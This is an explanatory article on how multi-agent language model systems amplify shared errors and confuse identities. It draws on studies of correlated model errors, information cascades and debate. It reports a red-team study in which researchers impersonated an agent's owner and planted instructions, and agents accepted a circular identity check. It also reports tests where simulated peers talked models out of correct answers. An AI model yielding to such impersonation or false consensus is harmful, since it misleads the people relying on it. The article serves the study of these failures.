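# Error amplification and identity confusion in multi-agent language model systems

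## How language model agents exchange messages

A language model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads messages, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs can enter one another's input. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, distinguishes designs in which each agent has its own role and tools from designs that give several agents the same role, usually for debate or voting.

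When agents exchange messages, they can repeat one agent's mistake until the whole group treats it as well supported, which is error amplification. An agent can also lose track of who wrote a message or which role is its own, which is identity confusion. Both failures stem from what text reaches an agent and how the surrounding software labels it.

### What an agent reads at each turn

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an entity that runs on a language model and can "plan and take actions to execute goals over multiple iterations". The model carries nothing over from one iteration to the next. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the software around the model normally sends the full conversation again with every request. All the text that the model reads before it produces its next output is called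 the context. Apart from what the model learned in training, the context is the only information an agent has.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat channels, tools and stored files, illustrates how software assembles a context. According to *System prompt*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the program starts each run with standing instructions on tool use, a short safety reminder and some facts about the machine. It then adds files from the agent's workspace, which contain operating rules, a persona and tone, the agent's name, facts about its user, and long-term notes. Daily logs stay on disk until the agent searches for them. By default, the program truncates any file longer than 12,000 characters. The rest of the context is the conversation, which includes messages from others, the agent's own earlier replies, and the results of its tool calls.

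An agent's name, owner and history are given to it as text, in the same input as everything else it reads. In Shapira and colleagues' set-up, the agents could also rewrite the files that held this text, including their own operating instructions. If an agent saves a mistaken claim to its notes, it can read the claim weeks later and treat it as established fact, long after the original message has left its input.

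### Many speakers in a format for two

Role tags divide the context into parts and label each part as coming from the system (the operator's instructions), the user, or the model, whose turns are labeled "assistant". Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface merges consecutive turns with the same role. The assistant tag doesn't prove that the model wrote a turn, because Anthropic lets developers insert assistant turns themselves.

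This format has room for two parties. Suppose that three agents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, share a group chat and have to end an office lease that requires two months' notice. Ada posts that the lease ends on 31 March. Ben answers that notice must then go out by 31 January. Cleo adds that 31 March looks right. A typical program would tag these three messages differently for each reader:

| Whose context | Ada's message | Ben's message | Cleo's message |
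|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | assistant | user, with the name "Ben" | user, with the name "Cleo" |
| Ben's | user, with the name "Ada" | assistant | user, with the name "Cleo" |
| Cleo's | user, with the name "Ada" | user, with the name "Ben" | assistant |

On Ada's next turn, the messages from Ben and Cleo arrive as a single block under the user tag. The tag separates Ada's words from everyone else's, but only the names, which are ordinary text inside the block, distinguish Ben from Cleo. If the office manager joins the chat, the manager's messages also go under the user tag, so the tag does not distinguish a human with authority from another agent.

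OpenClaw roughly follows this scheme. According to the *Messages* page of its documentation, the program puts a sender label before each group message, places messages received since the agent's last reply under a heading, and marks the current message as the one to answer. It puts earlier group messages in the user role as untrusted context. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a different arrangement. In a published copy of its input template, *chat template.jinja*, the marker for each turn has a slot where software can write a speaker's name instead of the bare role. The template still has only three kinds of marker, for user, assistant and system.

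Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the problem to training data, which normally puts every instruction under one user role. Software usually works around this by joining several people's messages under that role. A format they call "native" would give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested offered it, so they ran 26 models on the workaround. They tried three ways of writing the speaker's name: a phrase with "says", a colon, and explicit tags. The choice made little difference in a task where the model had to guard confidential data.

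Models vary widely in how well they handle many speakers. In one test by Yang and colleagues, simulated employees of different rank sent conflicting requests, and the model had to choose which to follow. A score of 100 meant that the model refused no valid requests and accepted no invalid ones. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3, and the much older and smaller Llama-3-8B scored 14.8. A model can score low because it misreads who is speaking or because it judges rank poorly, and the test does not separate the two. The speakers also represented people making requests rather than agents making claims, so the results apply only loosely to groups of agents.

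### Chains, stars and meshes

Agents usually communicate through text. The sender writes a message, the software copies it into the receiver's prompt, and the receiver processes it with the rest of the prompt. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this method but studies an experimental alternative, in which trained links pass one model's internal states to the next without any text. *RADAR* (2026) puts an agent's role and state in the system prompt, and the task, other agents' responses and any retrieved documents in the user prompt. Another agent's guess about a lease can therefore appear in the same user prompt as a page of the lease itself.

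*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes a cycle in which an agent plans, acts, broadcasts to its neighbours, receives their messages, writes to memory, and updates its picture of the situation before planning again. Anything the agent accepts in one round can shape what it broadcasts in the next.

Topology is the pattern of who reads whose messages. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gives working definitions of the three most common patterns:

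- In a chain, agents stand in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before. For a programming task the order might be design, code, review, test. Nobody coordinates and nothing goes back.
- In a star, a central agent, the orchestrator, sends instructions to specialists and collects their results. The specialists never communicate directly.
- In a mesh, each agent sees a list of its peers and can pass an instruction to any of them.

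The patterns differ in how many links connect the agents. With *n* agents, a chain has *n* − 1 one-way links, a star has 2(*n* − 1), and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1). For ten agents, that is 9, 18 and 90 links. In a chain of ten, a claim from the first agent takes nine steps to reach the last, and a claim from the last agent reaches no other agent. In a star, any claim can reach every agent within two steps if the orchestrator passes it on. In a mesh, it takes one step if the sender addresses every peer.

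In a shared channel such as a group chat, messages aren't addressed to particular agents, because every post goes to every member. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) follows an earlier survey in listing this "shared message pool" as a separate structure alongside layered, centralized and decentralized ones. However, papers use such terms loosely. *COOP²* (2026) uses "chain" for a system in which agents speak in order and each broadcasts to all the others, which is closer to a group chat than to a sequence in which each agent passes its output only to the next. Results about "chains" from two papers may therefore concern different kinds of systems.

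*MESA* notes that a topology fixes only which agents may exchange messages, while routing during the task determines which messages travel on towards the final output. It also notes that a system's design determines whether an agent can verify an incoming message for itself. This matters a good deal for errors. Cleo can check Ada's date with access to the lease, but not with access only to the chat.

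### Senses of amplification and of confidence

Suppose Ada misread the lease, which actually ends on 31 May. Researchers who say a group "amplified" such an error may mean any of three things, which are measured differently.

The error can spread from one of the three agents to all three. Here an agent "holds" an error if its messages assert it or its actions rely on it, regardless of what goes on inside the model. An agent can also state the error with more certainty, even if the number of agents that hold it stays the same. For example, Ada first writes "probably 31 March" and, after two replies, "confirmed, 31 March". Finally, the result can get worse, with the office giving up its rooms two months too soon.

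The spread of an error and a worse result do not always occur together. All three agents may hold the wrong date while the letter goes out with the correct one, because a separate program takes the date from the lease file. If Ada sends the letter, it may go out with the wrong date even though no other agent holds that date. An experiment can show spread by following each agent's answer from round to round. Showing that the group made the result worse requires a comparison, such as a single agent on the same task or several agents that vote without talking.

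"Confidence" is also ambiguous. It may mean how sure an agent says it is, in words or as a percentage. It may mean agreement, when a program or another agent treats the number of matching answers as a sign that the answer is right. Or it may mean how much the person reading the result trusts it. In the lease example, only one of the three agents read the lease. Each agent might say it is 60 per cent sure of the date, while a program that counts answers finds that all three agree. The office manager, who sees a note that three agents confirmed the date, may trust it more than any of the agents' own statements would justify.

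### The "Agents of Chaos" study

Much of the interest in these failures goes back to an exploratory study from February 2026, in which Shapira and colleagues at Northeastern University and other institutions ran six agents on OpenClaw and invited researchers to try to break them. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat platform Discord, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, memory files that persisted between sessions, an email account, and unrestricted access to the shell, the command line that controls the machine.

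The team first had the agents find and greet members of the laboratory by email, given only their names. The rest of the study was open-ended. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried impersonating people, putting emotional pressure on the agents, planting instructions and exhausting the machines' resources. The paper documents eleven case studies of failures and five other cases, mostly of attacks that the agents resisted. The team also published the Discord logs, so readers can check the paper's accounts against the conversations.

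Case studies of this kind can show that a failure occurs but not how often, and Shapira and colleagues state that estimating failure rates was not their goal. The participants deliberately looked for failures, and nobody counted how often agents handled similar messages without incident. The design also does not support comparing the two models, because the Kimi agents and the Claude agents ran on different servers with different owners.

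The study is also weak evidence about agents left to themselves, because humans initiated most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run in the first part of the study. In the web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that its agents are not meant for use by several people at once, and they describe the result as a "homebrewed" system. Some of the failures may be due more to this set-up than to agents in general. Anthropic also now lists newer models than those in the study: Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

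Two of the study's findings each rest on a single episode. The first, that "mutual reinforcement creates false confidence", comes from a case in which two agents confirmed each other's judgement of a suspicious email. The second, that "shared channels create identity confusion", comes from a case in which an agent mistook its own messages in a Discord channel for those of a twin.

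## What agreement is worth when models share errors

Two agents in the "Agents of Chaos" study correctly rejected a fraudulent email, but they confirmed their verdict with a check that could not have exposed a real theft. A researcher emailed the agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address and claimed to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had stolen Andy's credentials and now controlled his email and Discord accounts, so the agents should stop listening to the "fake Andy". Shapira and colleagues report that both agents refused at once. When challenged, they asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy replied there, "I am still me, your creator", and both agents treated this as proof. One of them remarked that the other had "caught it too" and called this "good redundancy".

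The check was circular and gave no evidence either way, because a thief in control of the Discord account would have sent much the same reply. The agents' agreement added little, because both relied on that account and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher offered other proofs of identity, such as a photograph, but Doug objected that the sender controlled those too. Shapira and colleagues consider the objection sound, but point out that it would leave an owner who really had lost the accounts unable to regain the agents' trust.

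Shapira and colleagues describe the agents' independence in two ways. In the case study, they criticise the agents for reinforcing each other's conclusions "rather than providing independent assessments". In the discussion, they write that the agents "independently assessed" the email, and they kept that wording in the later web version. Both descriptions can be true. Doug and Mira may well have judged the email separately before discussing it, which would make them independent in procedure. But their errors are independent only if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and agents can fail that condition badly without ever exchanging a message.

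### What independent agreement would justify

Suppose that three agents answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A "yes" from one agent is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. If the agents' errors are independent, these ratios multiply, so three "yes" answers give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, that the true answer is yes, which is a probability of 93%. Equivalently, each "yes" adds ln(7/3), about 0.85, to the log-odds, for a total of 2.54.

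That figure applies only when all three agree, which happens on 37% of questions. A majority vote over all questions would be right 78% of the time.

If two of the agents copy the third, their agreement is worth one opinion and the probability stays at 70%. Real cases lie between copying and independence. Suppose that on 44% of questions all three agents give a single shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they answer independently. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.44. All three are now right on 50% of questions and wrong on 15%. Shared errors have therefore made unanimity more common, raising it from 37% of questions to 65%, but less informative, since a unanimous answer is now right only 77% of the time.

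### The effective number of votes

A formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling converts a set of correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let *v* be the variance of this score across questions and *r* the average correlation between two agents' scores. The average score of *n* agents then has variance

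*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent agents has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Nine votes at *r* = 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two independent votes, and adding more agents with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 2.3.

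| Average correlation *r* | 3 agents | 9 agents | 30 agents | Ceiling (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number measures redundancy, not the probability that a unanimous answer is right. Two independent agents with 70% accuracy would be right 84% of the time when they agree. But if nine agents share one answer on 44% of questions, as in the example above, their unanimous answers are right only 71% of the time, hardly more often than one agent alone. Nine agents answering independently seldom all agree, so nearly all the unanimous answers come from the questions on which they share one answer.

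### Measured correlations between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The random rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while the Helm questions have four.

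Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who half know a subject would also tend to choose the same ones. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

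The 42% and 60% concern which wrong answer two models give, while *r* concerns whether they go wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven developers. In three of the tests (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), the models judged how short statements relate to one another, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. In a fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two replies to a prompt. Each test had 1,000 items.

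Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, ran a comparable test with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, though without computing *r*. The results of both studies are as follows:

| Test | Models | *r* | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
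| SNLI | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | – | – | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. People often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But this explains only part of the result, because the effective number rose only to 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label. Instructing the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

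In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to these shared errors. Unequal skill probably contributed too, because the models' individual scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and a simple majority vote counts every model's answer equally. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, and the vote did better than eleven of them. To do better than the vote, a user would have to know which models are strongest, which requires testing them on questions with known answers.

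Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried to separate skill from shared error. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points below it on a mix of easier ones. When the models had similar accuracy, combining answers from three different ones beat combining three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. Diversity therefore gave a small gain once the models were about equally good.

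### Copies of one model and models from different families

Doug and Mira were two copies of one model, and the evidence suggests that copies share more errors than different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The agents gave these answers before any communication with each other. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By Kish's formula, thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models are worth 1.65. Actual teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single agent.

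When Fortuna and Bertalanič also looked at each question separately, the copies' answers scattered around their model's average like independent draws, with correlations close to zero. But the average was wrong, and taking more draws could not correct it. Agents can therefore work in complete isolation and still make the same error. These were fairly small models (3 to 72 billion parameters) making numerical guesses, so the exact figures may not hold for two copies of Claude judging an email.

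Using models from different families, meaning different developers' product lines, seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

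When each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving *r* at 0.36 reduces it much more, to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in data from 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal states to predict whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli likewise found that pairs of judges from one family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and that the three most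 correlated pairs each combined judges from different families.

### When every model is wrong

Majority votes, and programs that choose which model should answer, can only return an answer that some model gave, so they fail whenever every model is wrong. Chen measured how often this happens in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers could add only about 11 points. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key could also make all 67 models appear wrong.

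The rate at which all the models are wrong together cannot be predicted from the pairwise correlation *r* or the effective number of votes. Chen proves that, with three or more models, the same error rates and pairwise correlations can occur with different rates of joint failure. For example, nine models might each be right 70% of the time, with *r* = 0.44 and therefore an effective number of votes of 2.0. If they share a single answer on 44% of questions and otherwise answer independently, all nine are wrong on 13% of questions. If the questions instead vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution) and the models answer independently at each level of difficulty, all nine are wrong on about 5%.

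In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that the language models would all fail on the same 2.1% of MATH-500 problems. The observed rate was 2.5 times as high. The gap was absent for pairs and widened as Chen added models, so pairwise correlation, the usual measure of diversity, is least reliable for large panels.

The format of a question also affects how often all the models get it wrong. On 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, at least one model got each question right when the models chose among four options. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them were wrong on 10 questions. With four options, a large pool will nearly always include a model that picks the right one, if only by luck. However, models that write their own answers can disagree even when all of them are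 wrong, and the user can take that disagreement as a warning.

### How far to trust a unanimous answer

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model's agreement with itself indicates that its answers are correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course each put questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. Agreement correlated positively with accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In a smaller check, Ding also found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers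 more often than expected by chance, at least among the smaller models.

Agreement among different models was a better guide to accuracy in Kohli's test. When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above their 63.1% on the other items, so unanimity was informative. But if the nine judges had been independent and equally accurate, their unanimous labels would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

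*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the most favourable results for agreement. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, the panel's most common answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. Agreement is a useful signal for someone who has no answer key and doesn't know which model is best, and it requires no training.

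Liu attributes the advantage to weaker correlation between errors. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Yet 0.47 is higher than any value Kohli measured across the four main tests, so low correlation cannot be the whole explanation. Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so two models can fail on the same problem, which raises *r*, without agreeing on a wrong answer.

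Liu's formula for what remains takes both effects into account. The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which all the models agree on one wrong answer. Let *M* be the number of models and *s* the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that others also tend to give. In the simplest version,

floor = *s*ᴹ × (probability that all *M* models are wrong).

Liu calculates the probability in brackets from the models' average accuracy and error correlation, assuming that difficulty varies smoothly from question to question. For four models with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.47, it is about 11%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the floor is the full 11%. If *s* is 0.5, the floor falls to 0.7%. Doug and Mira faced something close to a yes-or-no question, so any wrong answers were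 likely to match.

No rule based only on agreement can detect these errors, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Requiring more agreement does not help either, because the panel is already unanimous. Liu measured a floor of 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Unanimous answers were therefore right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a common tendency, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

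Two details weaken Liu's contrast between mathematics and science. The floor on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA. The panel also answered only 36.9% of the GPQA questions correctly, while the best single model in Chen's pool scored 84.6% on a subset of GPQA. Liu's set-up evidently got poor performance from capable models on science, and the value of unanimity might have been different if they had done better. Liu also concedes that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in skill, which fits the results of Kohli and of Manrique and colleagues.

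Asking models further questions can expose some errors that agreement alone hides. Gorbett and colleagues presented claims in opposing pairs, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the error looks the same as agreement on the truth.

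## How repetition turns into confidence

Agents can share a mistake without communicating, but when they do communicate, a message that merely repeats an earlier one can look like new support for it. Suppose the question is whether the office lease ends in March, with yes and no equally likely beforehand. Ada, who is right 70% of the time, reads the lease and answers yes. Ben and Cleo read only her message and give the same answer. Their copies add no evidence, so the probability that the lease ends in March stays at 70%, but a reader who treats the three messages as independent answers, each 70% reliable, would put it at 93%.

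### One witness counted three times

The reader's mistake is double counting, or using the same evidence more than once. A message should raise the reader's confidence in a claim only if the message is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, given what the reader already knows. Ben repeats Ada's answer whether it is right or wrong, so his message should not change the reader's confidence in that answer.

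A partial check provides some evidence, though less than a full opinion. Suppose Ben glances at the lease, catches a wrong answer 20% of the time and never objects to a right one. His agreement is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely if Ada is right as if she is wrong, which raises the probability that she is right from 70% to 74%.

Double counting can also compound. Ada reads two confirmations that both derive from her own message. If she treats them as independent evidence, her confidence rises from 70% to 93%. If Ben and Cleo confirm the date again and she counts those messages too, it reaches 98.6%, even though the group has looked at the lease only once.

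To avoid the mistake, an agent needs to know where each claim first came from and who passed it on. In a group chat, "Confirmed, March" reads the same whether Ben opened the lease or just read the chat.

### Information cascades

Repetition can mislead even people who reason perfectly. In the 1992 economics paper *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have private evidence that B is better. The one person with evidence for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had evidence for A, which cancels their own evidence for B, so they follow general opinion and also pick A. Everyone after that is in the same position, and all 100 eat at the worse restaurant.

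In the same year, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named the phenomenon in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade starts when earlier choices outweigh any evidence a person could have of their own. From then on, people make the same choice whatever their own evidence, so later people learn nothing from those choices.

In a simple version of their model, each person has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people both choose yes, the odds that yes is right are about 3 to 1. A third person whose own evidence points to no would still put the odds at 1.3 to 1 in favor of yes, and so would also choose yes, which means a cascade has begun after only two choices. Over a long sequence, the group ends up in a wrong cascade 25% of the time, and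 adding more people does not lower that rate. A majority vote of just nine independent people would be wrong only 10% of the time.

Some of the model's assumptions fit language model agents well. Agents in a group chat, or in a chain that passes on all earlier outputs, often answer in turn after seeing the earlier answers. An agent may also have evidence that others lack, such as a file that only it has opened.

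Other assumptions of the cascade model fit language model agents less well. People in the cascade model see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, while agents can quote a document or show a calculation. If every agent passed on all its evidence, later agents could weigh it and a cascade would not be inevitable. The cascade model also assumes that private evidence is independent. Copies of one language model tend to make the same errors, so agreement between two early answers is weaker evidence that they are correct than the theory implies.

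The largest difference is that people in the model know choices made after a cascade has started add no information, so they remain only about 75% sure even after ten people have agreed. Their cascades are fragile, because evidence that is right 80% of the time would be enough to change their minds. Double counting can make a cascade very hard to reverse. An agent that treated all ten choices as independent evidence would put the odds at nearly 5,000 to 1, and evidence that is right 99.9% of the time would not change its conclusion.

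### A model of debate

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. This usually goes on for several rounds and ends with a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. With counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, an agent answers correctly 60% of the time.

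In each round, all the agents answer at random according to their counts. Each agent then adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own. The process resembles Pólya's urn, a classic probability problem in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer, *S* the total of its counts and *n* the number of answers it reads. The count for the right answer is *pS*. If the agents it reads also hold an average belief of *p*, it should expect *np* of their answers to be right. Its expected belief after the round is

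(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A single debate can raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the average belief across many debates doesn't change.

The result assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Choi and colleagues prove that this assumption holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, when each agent rereads only its own answers, and when the agents form separate groups of identical members. It can fail when identical agents are connected in a line. Suppose three agents each start with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After one round their beliefs are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, so the middle agent's belief no longer equals the average of the beliefs it reads. When agents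 with different beliefs all see one another, a single agent's belief can drift, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all agents start with the same total count.

### More certainty without more evidence

The theorem concerns only the average belief, but the same updating rule implies that agents can become more certain even when that average stays the same. This is an inference from the model that Choi and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose five identical agents each have counts of 3 and 2, which give a belief of 0.6. The counts also determine how sure each agent is of that belief, measured here by a standard deviation of 0.20. If three of the five answers are right and two are wrong, each agent's counts become 6 and 4. The belief is still 0.6, but the standard deviation falls to 0.15.

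The spread falls whatever the five answers are:

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New counts | Belief in right answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 and 7 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 and 6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The agents have learned nothing that would justify this increase in certainty. They all started with the same counts and drew their answers at random from them, so no agent's answer gave the others new information. But the updating rule treats each answer as a new observation, so it double counts the same evidence. Some increase in certainty would be reasonable if each agent had consulted a different source.

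Lower spread makes an agent harder to correct. Five wrong answers would move an agent with counts of 3 and 2 from 0.6 to 0.3, but an agent with counts of 6 and 4 only to 0.4. After ten rounds in which three of the five answers were right each time, the counts would be 33 and 22, and five wrong answers would lower the belief only to 0.55. Good evidence that arrived late, such as a message from someone who had read the lease, would also move the belief less.

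The table also shows why debate can do slightly worse than voting. A majority vote would be right 68.3% of the time on the first answers, but 66.7% of the time after one round of debate. After that round, about 9% of groups lean towards the wrong answer, and all five agents lean together because they have read the same answers.

Nobody knows whether language models keep anything like these counts. Choi and colleagues checked the model against accuracy, which is easier to measure, by running five copies of a small model on seven tests. The averages were as follows:

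| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

These are small models from 2024, but debate also gave little benefit over voting with three GPT-4 agents. Their scores under the two methods differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points on four tests.

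Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but real debates can lower it. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions was 80.2% in both the first and the fifth round, while its accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was already down to 77.4% in the first listed round, compared with 87.1% for one agent working alone. If that round came after the first exchange of answers, the exchange itself lowered accuracy, which a martingale cannot explain.

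### Agents surrounded by a false consensus

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively*, tested how easily other agents can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. They named this after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as remembering that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They first had 13 models each answer 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. A language model then picked the most plausible wrong option for each question, and simulated peers argued for it before the tested model answered again.

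In one version the peers simply agreed with each other. In another they had five assigned roles: one proposed the false answer, one invented supporting details, one stressed the consensus, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. The table gives results for six of the models. The last two columns show how many of a model's originally correct answers became wrong.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Lost to agreeing peers | Lost to peers with roles |
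|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 99.5% |

High accuracy on a subject gave limited protection. On general knowledge questions, models answering alone were wrong only 9.4% of the time, but they changed 48.1% of their correct answers when the peers agreed on a false one.

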